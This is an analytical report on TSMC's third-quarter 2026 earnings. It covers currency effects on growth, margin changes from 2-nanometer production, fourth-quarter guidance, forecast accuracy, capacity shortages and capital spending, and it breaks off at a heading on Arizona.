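The 2026 revenue and margins are from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. The 2025 figures are from TSMC's management report for the fourth quarter of that year. Operating profit in the two 2026 quarters is revenue multiplied by the operating margin, so it is approximate.

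Profit grew faster than revenue compared with a year earlier, but more slowly than revenue compared with the previous quarter. A weaker Taiwan dollar and more profitable factories explain much of the year-over-year growth. Quarterly growth was slower because of the new 2-nanometer process and a large one-time gain in the second quarter.

### Compared with the forecasts

Revenue was about $0.9 billion above the top of TSMC's guidance, as the monthly sales had already shown. Gross margin was 66.4%, within the forecast range of 65% to 67%, and operating margin was 58.7%, above the forecast range of 56% to 58%.

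The operating margin did better than the gross margin because TSMC spent less on research, administration and selling than its guidance implied. The midpoints of the two guidance ranges were nine percentage points apart, which implied operating expenses of about NT$130 billion on the revenue TSMC expected. It spent NT$116.43 billion, or 7.8% of revenue, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

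Net profit was 2.2% above the NT$746.3 billion that analysts surveyed by LSEG had expected, and 3.2% above another average of analysts' estimates, NT$739.5 billion, which 张 cited.

Those analysts already knew the revenue, and the gross margin was almost exactly the 66.5% they expected, so most of the surprise must have come from lower operating expenses, other income or tax. Profit beat LSEG's estimate by about NT$17 billion. If analysts had assumed that operating expenses would be 9% of revenue, as the guidance implied, lower expenses could account for about NT$15 billion of that after tax.

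张 took the results as confirmation that demand for AI chips was still rising. The revenue somewhat supports that view, but the amount by which profit beat estimates probably doesn't, since TSMC's spending on research and administration has little to do with how many chips its customers want.

### Why revenue grew by both 50.9% and 41.2%

Both growth rates are correct, and the change in the exchange rate accounts for the whole difference.

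In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC recorded each US dollar of sales as NT$29.91 on average. Dividing its third-quarter 2026 revenue in Taiwan dollars by the same revenue in US dollars gives an average rate of about NT$31.98. A sale at the same US dollar price therefore added 6.9% more to revenue in Taiwan dollars.

To combine the two changes, one has to multiply them:

1.412 × (31.98 ÷ 29.91) ≈ 1.51

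Adding 41.2% and 6.9% gives only 48.1%. The remaining 2.8 percentage points arise because the better exchange rate also applied to the additional sales.

At the previous year's exchange rate, TSMC's revenue would have been about NT$1,397 billion. The weaker Taiwan dollar added the other NT$97 billion. The 41.2% growth figure excludes this currency effect, so it is the better guide to demand.

The currency had an even larger effect on profit. Most of TSMC's costs are in Taiwan dollars and did not rise with the exchange rate, so most of the NT$97 billion became operating profit. Without the NT$97 billion, operating profit would have grown by roughly 56% instead of 75%. The true effect was somewhat smaller, because TSMC has some costs in US dollars, including those of its Arizona factories.

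The increase was also smaller for American investors who hold TSMC's shares through New York. Earnings per New York-traded unit, which represents five ordinary shares, rose 57.5%, from $2.92 to $4.60.

The exchange rate had much less effect on the comparison with the second quarter, when it averaged about NT$31.60 to the US dollar. It also had almost no effect on TSMC beating its revenue guidance, which was in US dollars. The NT$32 rate that TSMC assumed for its margins was almost exactly the actual rate.

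### Where the growth came from

High-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue, up from 66% in the second quarter and 57% a year earlier. Its sales rose 22% from the second quarter, which accounted for about four-fifths of TSMC's quarterly growth. Sales of smartphone chips rose 10% and made up 21% of revenue. Sales of car chips rose 23% but made up only 4% of revenue.

Growth since the third quarter of 2025 was even more concentrated in HPC, which accounted for more than 90% of it. In US dollars, HPC revenue rose from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while smartphone revenue stayed at just under $10 billion.

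Not all of that came from AI accelerators. According to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, TSMC also saw demand for networking chips and for the CPUs that AI agents use. These are largely AI products, but TSMC's narrow definition of AI accelerators excludes them. The summary also describes consumer markets as struggling with higher component prices, so laptops and game consoles are unlikely to explain much of the increase in HPC.

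The split by process node shows which production lines the growth came from. The last column below is an estimate that assumes wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue.

| Process node | Share of wafer revenue, Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Estimated change in sales from Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer | none | 3% | 8% | roughly tripled |
| 3-nanometer | 23% | 30% | 33% | about +30% |
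| 5-nanometer | 37% | 33% | 28% | about the same |
| 7-nanometer | 14% | 11% | 10% | slightly higher |
| Older | 26% | 23% | 21% | slightly higher |

Sales of 5-nanometer chips hardly changed, but their share fell by five percentage points because everything else grew. This fits with TSMC converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. The 3-nanometer process contributed about half of the growth in wafer revenue over the quarter, and the 2-nanometer process contributed more than a third.

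The jump in 2-nanometer sales is the weaker of the two as evidence about AI, because the new iPhones contributed to it. TSMC's 2-nanometer revenue rose by roughly NT$80 billion over the quarter, or somewhat less because wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue, but smartphone revenue rose by only about NT$29 billion.

Part of the difference is probably due to Apple moving from one node to the other. Its previous iPhone processors used the 3-nanometer process, so the move to 2-nanometer raises sales of the new node and lowers sales of the old one. Some 2-nanometer production may also have gone to HPC customers.

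Sales of 3-nanometer chips rose by about 30% even as Apple moved its newest phone processors off that process. The most likely reason is demand for AI server chips, which were already filling the 3-nanometer lines in the second quarter.

TSMC's customers also showed no sign of taking longer to pay for their larger orders. The amount they owed fell from 29 days' worth of sales to 28. That is mildly reassuring about Nvidia and TSMC's other direct customers, but it does not show whether CoreWeave could pay Nvidia.

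### More wafers or more valuable wafers

TSMC's revenue can grow because it ships more wafers, because it charges more for the same kind of wafer, or because customers switch to more expensive kinds, which is a change in product mix. Wafer shipment figures help separate the effect of volume from the effects of price and mix.

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16.4% more than in 2024, counting smaller wafers as fractions of the standard 12-inch size. Revenue in US dollars grew by 35.9%, so revenue per wafer rose by about 17%, from roughly $6,980 to $8,150. Shipment volume and revenue per wafer contributed about equally to growth.

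In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped 4.085 million wafers, with revenue of about $8,100 per wafer. It would have needed to ship almost 5.8 million wafers, 41% more, to reach $46.72 billion a year later at the same revenue per wafer.

TSMC shipped more wafers during the quarter, which was the main reason its inventory fell from 87 days to 82, according to AlphaSense. But a 41% increase in shipments in a year is hard to believe when much of TSMC's extra output came from existing factories. If shipments had grown by 16.4% again, revenue per wafer would have had to rise by about 21%, to roughly $9,800.

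A change in product mix could explain much of such a rise. The two newest and most expensive processes brought in 41% of wafer revenue, up from 23% a year earlier. When TSMC uses a production line for 3-nanometer wafers instead of 5-nanometer ones, revenue per wafer rises even if prices stay the same.

Revenue per wafer can't separate this effect from price increases. It also includes income from advanced packaging, which raises revenue but not the number of wafers. TSMC's growth of 41% therefore doesn't mean it delivered 41% more AI chips. The increase in computing power could be larger or smaller than that, since a newer chip can do more work than an older one of the same size.

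### Why the gross margin fell

TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, after rising in each of the previous four quarters. It fell because production costs grew by about 22%, faster than revenue. TSMC said the main reason was the start of 2-nanometer production.

Depreciation explains much of this, because it stays largely the same however few wafers a factory makes. Suppose the machines in a new factory depreciate by NT$10 billion a quarter. Depreciation then adds NT$1 million to the cost of each wafer if the factory makes 10,000 that quarter, but only NT$200,000 if it makes 50,000. Early production also tends to have more defects, so TSMC has fewer working chips to sell from each wafer.

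Making more 2-nanometer wafers raises the margin on each one, but it also makes this less profitable product a larger share of total sales. TSMC was also expanding production in stages at two sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and each stage brings new machines that start to depreciate. The average margin can therefore fall for several quarters while the 2-nanometer process steadily becomes more profitable.

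If 2-nanometer production lowered TSMC's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points, as Huang had forecast in July, the rest of the business had a gross margin of about 70%. Since the overall margin was 66.4% and 2-nanometer chips made up about 8% of revenue, their own margin would then have been only about 20% to 32%. It may have been lower, because the 8% is their share of wafer revenue, and their share of total revenue was somewhat smaller.

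The overall margin fell by much less than 3 to 4 points because other things improved, as Huang had expected. The slightly weaker Taiwan dollar probably added a little under half a point.

TSMC (2026) had announced in April that 2-nanometer production would lower its gross margin in the second half, and the margin fell slightly less than the midpoint of its July guidance implied. The fall was therefore not a sign of weaker demand. If TSMC had been short of orders, idle machines or pressure to cut prices would have made a gross margin of 66% hard to reach.

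Factories outside Taiwan also lower the margin because they generally cost more to build and run. AlphaSense puts this effect at close to 2 percentage points in 2026 and reports that TSMC expects it to grow to 3 to 4 points over the next few years as more US factories start production. Overseas factories were already lowering the margin in the second quarter, so they explain little of the decline since then. Their effect will probably outlast that of 2-nanometer production, which should fade as output grows and the machines age.

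Exchange rates matter more in the comparison with 2025. A 1% change in the US dollar's value against the Taiwan dollar moves TSMC's gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points, according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's October 2025 call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A 6.9% change therefore adds about 2.8 points, though the effect was probably a little smaller in 2026 because costs had become a smaller share of revenue. Currency thus explains between 2 and 3 points of the margin's 6.9-point rise over the year.

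The rest of TSMC's business improved by more than the other 4 points or so, because it also had to cover the cost of the new 2-nanometer process, which had no sales in the third quarter of 2025. In the quarters between, TSMC attributed its rising margin mainly to cost savings and fuller use of its factories. Higher prices may have helped too.

### Why net profit rose only 8% from the second quarter

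Operating profit rose 14.3% from the second quarter, according to the analyst 紀緯明, cited by 蘇 (2026) in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因*. Net profit rose only 8.0%, because a gain of NT$63 billion on TSMC's shares in Vanguard had raised the second-quarter figure.

The broker KGI pointed out at the time, in *一百分的財報，但市場期待更多* (2026), that this gain was the main reason second-quarter net profit exceeded expectations, while operating profit was in line with KGI's forecast.

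TSMC said the Vanguard gain added NT$2.24 to second-quarter earnings per share, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Without it, earnings would have been NT$25.01 per share instead of NT$27.25. The third quarter's NT$29.43 was 17.7% higher than NT$25.01, so profit excluding the gain grew about as fast as revenue.

Profit excluding the gain kept up with revenue only because tax took a smaller share of it, about 16% compared with roughly 19% in the second quarter. The operating margin fell, so that profit figure makes the quarter look slightly better than it was. Operating profit leaves out both the Vanguard shares and tax, which makes it the better measure of how TSMC's chip business did.

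The Vanguard gain doesn't affect the 68.7% year-over-year increase in net profit, since neither third quarter included it. Net profit grew more slowly than operating profit, which rose 75%, because non-operating income rose only 40% and taxes were about 16% of profit, up from 14% a year earlier.

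## The fourth-quarter forecast and where the 61% comes from

TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for October through December. It expected a gross margin of 65% to 67% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. Analysts had expected revenue of $50.35 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). The bottom of TSMC's range was about 4% above that.

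### Three growth rates from one forecast

TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $33.73 billion, or NT$1,046 billion. The forecast growth rate from that quarter depends on the currency and the point chosen in the forecast range.

| | Revenue (US$ billion) | Growth from Q4 2025 | Growth from Q3 2026 | Revenue at NT$31.8 (NT$ billion) | Growth from Q4 2025 in Taiwan dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
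| Bottom | 52.3 | 55% | 12% | 1,663 | 59% |
| Midpoint | 53.3 | 58% | 14% | 1,695 | 62% |
| Top | 54.3 | 61% | 16% | 1,727 | 65% |

The 61% figure compares the upper end of the forecast, US$54.3 billion, with sales of US$33.73 billion a year earlier. On the call, Huang cited 58% growth, based on the midpoint of the forecast.

Growth rates are higher in Taiwan dollars because the currency was stronger a year earlier, averaging NT$31.01 to the US dollar in the fourth quarter of 2025. At NT$31.8, each US dollar of sales would convert to 2.5% more Taiwan dollars than it did then, compared with a 6.9% increase in the third quarter.

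News reports presented the forecast range in different ways. *«تي إس إم سي» التايوانية تتوقع نمو الإيرادات 61% في الربع الرابع* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, gives growth as 61% in its headline and "up to 61%" in its first sentence. Anyone who read only the headline would have mistaken the top of the range for the whole forecast. EconoTimes put 58% in its headline and explained that this was the midpoint, while Nordqvist gave the range in dollars without a growth rate.

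Journalists had used the upper end of a TSMC forecast before. In October 2025, TSMC (2025) forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $32.2 billion to $33.4 billion, and RTÉ's *TSMC expects AI megatrend to strengthen, as profit blows past forecasts* (2025) described this as growth of "as much as 24%". The midpoint implied 22%. Revenue grew by 25.5%, which was closer to the upper end.

### Why growth would jump from 41% to 58%

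At the midpoint of its forecast, TSMC would add about $6.6 billion to its quarterly revenue in the fourth quarter, almost the same as the $6.5 billion it added in the third. Growth from the previous quarter would slow slightly, from 16% to 14%, even though year-over-year growth would rise from 41.2% to 58%.

Year-over-year growth would rise anyway because TSMC's revenue grew by only 1.9% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, after growing by 10.1% the quarter before. If it had grown by 10.1% again, fourth-quarter revenue would have been about $36.4 billion, and the midpoint of the new forecast would represent year-over-year growth of 46% instead of 58%.

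Phones are unlikely to account for much of a $6.6 billion increase in a single quarter. TSMC doesn't break down its forecast by use, but smartphone revenue was about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If that rose by about a tenth, as it did between the same two quarters of 2025, it would add only about $1 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from high-performance computing.

### How the quarter fits the forecast for the year

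TSMC also raised its forecast for growth in 2026 to about 44% in US dollars. This follows almost entirely from the fourth-quarter forecast, because the other three quarters were already over. In billions of dollars:

35.90 + 40.20 + 46.72 + 53.3 ≈ 176.1

Revenue in 2025 was $122.42 billion, so 2026 revenue of $176.1 billion would be an increase of 43.9%. The increase would be 43.0% at the bottom of the fourth-quarter forecast range and 44.7% at the top. The full-year figure of 44% therefore adds no information about demand beyond the quarterly forecast.

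In July, TSMC forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by slightly more than 40%, which implied fourth-quarter revenue of about $50 billion. Analysts' estimate of $50.35 billion suggests they had more or less accepted that forecast. If the July forecast is taken as exactly 40%, the new one raises TSMC's expected revenue for the year by about $4.7 billion. Roughly a third of the increase came from the strong third quarter, and the rest from higher expectations for the fourth.

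### The margin forecast

At the midpoint, gross margin would be 66.0%, down from 66.4% in the third quarter. Huang attributed the decline to the rapid increase in 2-nanometer production and the cost of overseas factories, which higher productivity partly offset.

The exchange rate probably explains about half of this small decline. The Taiwan dollar averaged about NT$31.98 in the third quarter, and TSMC's forecast assumed a rate of NT$31.8, about 0.6% stronger. By the company's rule of thumb, that lowers the gross margin by roughly 0.2 percentage points. At NT$33, the same rule would add about 1.5 points, enough to lift the midpoint above the top of the current range.

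The midpoint for operating margin was 57.5%, down from 58.7% in the third quarter. The gap between the gross and operating margin midpoints implies operating expenses of about NT$144 billion, up from NT$116 billion. That increase of about 24% seems high, and TSMC had just spent less than its previous guidance implied, so the operating margin may well beat the forecast. Even at the midpoints, operating profit would be about NT$975 billion, 11% more than in the third quarter.

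### How accurate TSMC's forecasts have been

TSMC's revenue forecasts have been close but consistently a little low. For the fourth quarter of 2024, for instance, TSMC (2024) forecast $26.1 billion to $26.9 billion and took in $26.88 billion. The table shows the eight quarters starting with that one.

| Quarter | Forecast (US$ billion) | Result (US$ billion) | Position in the range | Difference from the midpoint |
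|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 26.1–26.9 | 26.88 | Inside, near the top | +1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 25.0–25.8 | 25.53 | Inside | +0.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 28.4–29.2 | 30.07 | Above | +4.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 33.10 | Above | +2.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.73 | Above | +2.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | Above | +2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | At the top | +1.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | Above | +3.4% |

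Revenue never fell below the midpoint and averaged 2.3% above it. If TSMC beat its fourth-quarter midpoint by the same percentage, revenue would be about $54.5 billion, 62% more than a year earlier. The smallest difference in the table would give growth of 59%, and the largest 65%. So 61% is a reasonable guess at the result, though a misleading summary of TSMC's forecast.

However, all eight quarters fell within a boom. When demand for chips slumped in late 2022, TSMC forecast fourth-quarter sales of $19.9 billion to $20.7 billion and took in $19.93 billion. For the next quarter it forecast $16.7 billion to $17.5 billion and took in $16.72 billion. Both results were just above the bottom of the range, so investors couldn't count on TSMC to beat the midpoint of its forecast if demand weakened again.

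The new range was $2 billion wide, compared with $1.2 billion in each of the previous five quarters. Relative to revenue, it was about as wide as in the second half of 2025, so the wider range doesn't necessarily mean TSMC was less sure of its forecast.

### Why the forecast is usually close, and what could go wrong

When TSMC made the forecast, it had seen two weeks of the quarter's sales, and most of the AI accelerators due by the end of December were already in production.

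The shortage of capacity also helps TSMC forecast sales, because it can predict its factories' output better than it can predict orders. TSMC said on the October call that demand still exceeded supply even after it allowed for data centers' power supply and customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

A queue of customers protects TSMC's sales less within a single quarter than over a year. TSMC can give another customer the production slots for wafers it hasn't started, but it can't sell one company's half-finished chips to another. If a large customer asked for later delivery, TSMC probably couldn't replace those sales before the new year.

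At the midpoint, TSMC would sell about $580 million worth of chips and services a day. If less than two days' worth of deliveries slipped from December into January, revenue would fall below $52.3 billion, the bottom of the forecast range. For the same reason, a small beat isn't very significant. The third quarter's revenue was $1.5 billion above the midpoint of its forecast, or about three days of sales.

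Production problems are another risk. An earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 forced TSMC to scrap some unfinished wafers, and its revenue that quarter beat the midpoint by the smallest margin in the table. In the fourth quarter of 2026, TSMC was counting on a rapid increase in output from its 2-nanometer process, which had contributed more than a third of the growth in wafer revenue in the third quarter. If TSMC expected the process to bring in a third of the next $6.6 billion of growth, losing half of that contribution would take revenue from the midpoint to the bottom of the range.

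Shortages at other suppliers could also cause delays. The analyst Laura Chen asked on the call about memory and packaging materials. A missing part could hold up a finished processor that TSMC had counted on delivering.

### What monthly sales would have to look like

Because TSMC publishes its sales every month, investors could start checking the forecast in November. At NT$31.8 to the dollar, the forecast range equals NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion, or an average of NT$554 billion to NT$576 billion a month. The average month would have to be 8% to 12% higher than September's NT$512 billion and well above August's record of NT$515 billion.

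This yardstick works only if the exchange rate stays near NT$31.8. In October 2025, Reuters converted TSMC's third-quarter sales of NT$989.92 billion into $32.47 billion and concluded that they were at the midpoint of the forecast (*TSMC posts forecast-beating Q3 revenue surge on AI boom*, 2025). A week later TSMC reported $33.10 billion, above the top of the forecast range. Reuters had used a rate of about NT$30.5 to the dollar, but the quarter's average was NT$29.91.

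Focus Taiwan (2025) instead converted the forecast into Taiwan dollars at TSMC's assumed rate of NT$29 to the US dollar, which put the top of the range at NT$957 billion. The same sales then appeared to beat it by 3.4%, compared with only 0.3% in US dollars. The difference arose because the Taiwan dollar was weaker than TSMC had assumed, which made its US dollar sales worth more in Taiwan dollars. Focus Taiwan mistakenly attributed the difference to a stronger Taiwan dollar.

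Each 1% fall in the Taiwan dollar means TSMC needs 1% more sales in that currency to meet its forecast. At NT$33 to the US dollar, TSMC would need average monthly sales of NT$575 billion to NT$597 billion to stay within its forecast range. October's sales of NT$586.89 billion were above the range at an exchange rate of NT$31.8, but in the middle of it at about NT$33, the rate used in EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026).

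A single month's sales can also be misleading because TSMC's sales vary within a quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, October's sales were about 5% above the quarter's monthly average and December's were about 4% below it. In the third quarter of 2026, the first month, July, was the weakest, at 6% below the average.

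## What TSMC said about capacity and capital spending

On the October 15 call, TSMC said that it couldn't make enough advanced chips to meet demand and that supply would be even tighter in 2027, as 박 reported. It kept its capital budget for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion and gave no figure for 2027. It was trying to get more chips out of its existing factories until new ones opened.

### Which chips were in short supply

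TSMC's capacity shortage was in its newest processes and in the packaging of AI accelerators. Huang said CoWoS capacity was still tight, according to *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026).

TSMC's building plans suggest that the shortage of 3-nanometer chips was serious and that the company expected it to last more than a year. Wei said that TSMC had generally stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, according to a transcript published by Wallstreetcn. The 3-nanometer process had been in production since 2022, yet TSMC was preparing four more factories for it.

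TSMC had been describing a shortage for at least a year. In October 2025, it told analysts that capacity for AI chips was very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to Statementdog. In January 2026, Wei said the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's wafers, not electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

By June, Wei was saying, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also told shareholders that TSMC would not be able to meet demand for a long time (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). In July he said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*).

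TSMC repeated the message after the October results. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported on November 23 that TSMC's advanced capacity was still short. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president and chair of Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said that day that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, so a reassuring message was to be expected.

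Wei's statements are consistent, but they don't show how many more wafers TSMC could sell if it had them. A shortage also gives customers a reason to ask for more than they need, in the hope of getting enough. TSMC says it allows for this by making its own estimate of demand. If that estimate is too high, the shortage could end sooner than customers' requests suggest.

### Who gets the chips

TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its output among customers, and the best available account comes from suppliers. Nvidia and Apple were still taking most of the advanced process and packaging capacity in September, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Amazon's chip design subsidiary, Annapurna, had recently received more 3-nanometer capacity because it was sending more AI chip designs to production.

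A company that can't meet demand can usually raise prices until some buyers drop out. TSMC seems to do this only to a limited extent. In June, Wei told shareholders he would keep prices stable, according to Morales. In October, he said TSMC set prices according to the market, the customer's needs and where the wafers were made, and that wafers made in the United States were priced differently from those made in Taiwan.

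If TSMC keeps prices below what some customers would pay, it can't allocate wafers by price alone. It probably relies heavily on long-term planning, since customers share their product plans years ahead. That would favor Nvidia and Apple, which have ordered in large volumes for years, over a company that decides late to design its own AI chip.

### Capital spending in 2026

TSMC raised its capital budget by $8 billion in July. Huang reiterated the new range on October 15, and Focus Taiwan reported it as unchanged. Wei said on the October call that TSMC was increasing its capital expenditure to support customers, but the increase was relative to 2025, not to the July budget.

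TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter, according to LSEG, and less in the third. The fourth-quarter figures below are what TSMC would have to spend to stay within its budget.

| 2026 | Capital expenditure (US$ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.1 | 31% |
| Second quarter | 15.7 | 39% |
| Third quarter | 13.84 | 30% |
| Fourth quarter (needed to meet the budget) | 19.4–23.4 | 36–44% |
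| Full year (budget) | 60–64 | 34–36% |

TSMC spent $40.64 billion in the first three quarters, almost exactly what it spent in all of 2025. To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and to reach the top it would have to spend 69% more.

A jump of that size is possible. In 2024, TSMC's capital expenditure rose by about 75% between the third and fourth quarters, from $6.4 billion to $11.2 billion. Between the same quarters of 2025, it rose by only 19%. Spending varies between quarters because it depends on when machines arrive and when TSMC pays for them.

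TSMC's spending could also miss the range even if the company's view of demand hasn't changed. Huang said the supply of chipmaking equipment was tight, and if a machine arrives in January instead of December, its cost counts toward 2027. In October 2024, TSMC expected to spend slightly more than $30 billion that year, but it spent $29.8 billion.

TSMC's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is 34% to 36% of revenue, only slightly higher than the roughly 33% it spent in both 2024 and 2025. The share was about 44% in 2023, when revenue fell. TechSoda's figure of around 30% for those three years is therefore too low.

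TSMC can pay for its factories without borrowing much. Its operations brought in about NT$920 billion of cash in the third quarter, roughly twice the NT$443 billion it spent on factories and equipment. Even if it spent $23.4 billion (about NT$744 billion) in the fourth quarter, that would be less than its operations brought in during the third. TSMC also held NT$4 trillion in cash and securities, so the rising interest rates that hurt CoreWeave did not directly threaten its plans.

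### 2027 and later

Huang said it was too early to give a capital budget for 2027. He said TSMC would spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, but that commits the company to very little. TSMC spent about $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. If it spends $62 billion in 2026, it can pass that total with another $39 billion across 2027 and 2028, even though its average annual spending would then fall by more than two-thirds.

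TSMC's other comments suggest that it had no such plan. 박 reported that the company expected its capital expenditure to become much larger. Analysts had also expected an increase. According to Wallstreetcn, the average estimate of 2027 capital expenditure in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

Huang was also confident that revenue would grow faster than capital expenditure in future, according to Newtalk's *年年砸千億美元仍不夠？* (2026). This would be a change from 2026, when TSMC planned to increase capital expenditure by 47% to 56% and expected revenue to grow by about 44%. If capital expenditure reached $90 billion in 2027, in line with the highest analyst estimates, it would be 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget, and revenue would have to grow by more than 45% to outpace it. With spending of $75 billion, revenue growth of 21%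 would be enough. Huang may have been thinking of a longer period, in which case capital expenditure could still grow faster than revenue in a single year.

Wei was more cautious about 2027 than the comments on AI suggest. He said TSMC was planning its 2027 business prudently because higher component prices and economic uncertainty were still affecting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets.

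This caution is compatible with a tighter supply of AI chips. Phone processors and AI accelerators use some of the same production lines, so if phone makers ordered less, TSMC could give the freed capacity to AI customers. Weak phone sales would then shorten the wait for capacity before they left any machines idle. A fall in AI orders while demand for phones and PCs was also weak would be more serious for TSMC.

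At the shareholders' meeting in June, someone asked Wei when capital expenditure would level off and which signals would make TSMC cut it. Wei wasn't sure when it would level off, and said TSMC's confidence in the next few years rested on forecasts from customers and from their own customers, according to TechNews. Morningstar, the investment research firm, similarly described July's budget increase as a response to large cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. TSMC's spending plans are therefore not independent evidence of AI demand.

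### Why money doesn't bring chips at once

A new chip factory typically takes two to three years to build and equip, and another year or two to reach full output. The dates Wei gave in October for two factories show how much these times vary.

TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had begun building its second factory in Arizona and expected production to start there in 2026. By October 2026 the building was finished and TSMC was installing the machines. Wei expected production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than in the most recent plan but almost five years after the announcement. TSMC had also just decided to add another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and expected production to start there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the decision. TSMC has far more experience building in Taiwan, and it may have prepared the Tainan site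 in advance.

| Factory | Process | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, already planned | 3-nanometer | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometer | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, announced in October | 3-nanometer | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 3-nanometer | 2028 |

The building needs filtered air, very pure water and a lot of electricity, and it has to shield the machines from vibration. TSMC then has to get the machines, and it can't speed this up much by paying more, because a few suppliers make the most important ones and other chipmakers want them too. ASML, one of those suppliers, already expected to struggle to meet demand through 2028.

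Once the machines are in place, engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps until the new factory makes chips as reliably as an existing one. The share of working chips on a wafer is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large AI processors, a 50% yield gives TSMC's customer 30 working chips and an 80% yield gives 48, or 60% more from the same machines. Early in production, a factory can therefore run all day and still deliver far fewer working chips than it eventually will.

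Processing and packaging take another four or five months, so a factory that starts volume production in the third quarter of 2027 may not supply data centers with many AI accelerators before 2028.

Wei said that TSMC was building nearly 20 factories around the world, more than ever before. It planned 13 plants for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six factories abroad. Wallstreetcn's summary of the call also mentions nearly 25 projects. The figure of nearly 20 is more likely to be right for factories, because it appears in the transcript and matches Wei's breakdown, which adds up to 18 or 19.

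TSMC was also preparing capacity for A14, the next major process after 2-nanometer. The company expected trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so A14 won't relieve the shortage in 2027 either.

### Faster ways to make more chips

TSMC can increase its supply of 3-nanometer chips most quickly by converting existing production lines, because the building and its water and power supply are already there and many of the machines can be kept. It was refitting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to work on 3-nanometer wafers.

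Every line converted to 3-nanometer production makes fewer 5-nanometer wafers. AI server chips had been filling the 5-nanometer lines as well, so some of the extra 3-nanometer output displaces other AI chips. A converted line also probably turns out fewer wafers than before, because a 3-nanometer wafer needs more processing steps. TSMC still gains if customers value the newer chips more. Wei said the company was also shifting capacity back and forth among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes, which lets it use machines where the most orders are waiting.

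TSMC was also trying to increase the output of its existing lines, including those for 2-nanometer chips. It expected its annual capacity for 2-nanometer and closely related processes to more than double in 2027. Much of that growth would come from the increase already under way, so it would require less new equipment than the doubling suggests. For example, if capacity rose steadily from nothing to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, the average for the year would be 50,000 a month. Annual capacity would then double in 2027 even if TSMC added no machines after December.

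Adding packaging lines is another quick way to deliver more accelerators, provided there are enough processors and memory chips to package. The lines generally need cheaper equipment than wafer production does, and TSMC can install them in buildings that other companies no longer need. In 2024 it bought a display factory in Tainan from the Taiwanese company Innolux and turned it into a packaging plant.

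In July, Wei also said TSMC would welcome more suppliers of advanced packaging because they would give customers more flexibility (Taiwan's Central News Agency, 2026, *台積電：先進封裝產能吃緊 樂見廠商投入新技術*). TSMC gives up some packaging revenue to these suppliers, but it can sell more wafers if a shortage of packaging was limiting customers' orders.

Newer accelerators are harder to package because they are larger. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a machine can print in a single exposure, about 26 by 33 millimeters. Wei said that TSMC was already producing five-reticle packages and was developing versions of nine and 14 reticles. By area alone, a standard round wafer has room for 16 five-reticle packages but only five 14-reticle packages. In practice fewer fit, because large rectangles leave much unused space around the edge of a circle. TSMC is working on a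 method called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of wafers and should waste less material.

The larger packages hold more chips, so a wafer can yield fewer packages without providing less computing power. The number of accelerators shipped, or of CoWoS wafers, is therefore a poor guide to how much AI computing TSMC's customers are getting.

### What Arizona adds

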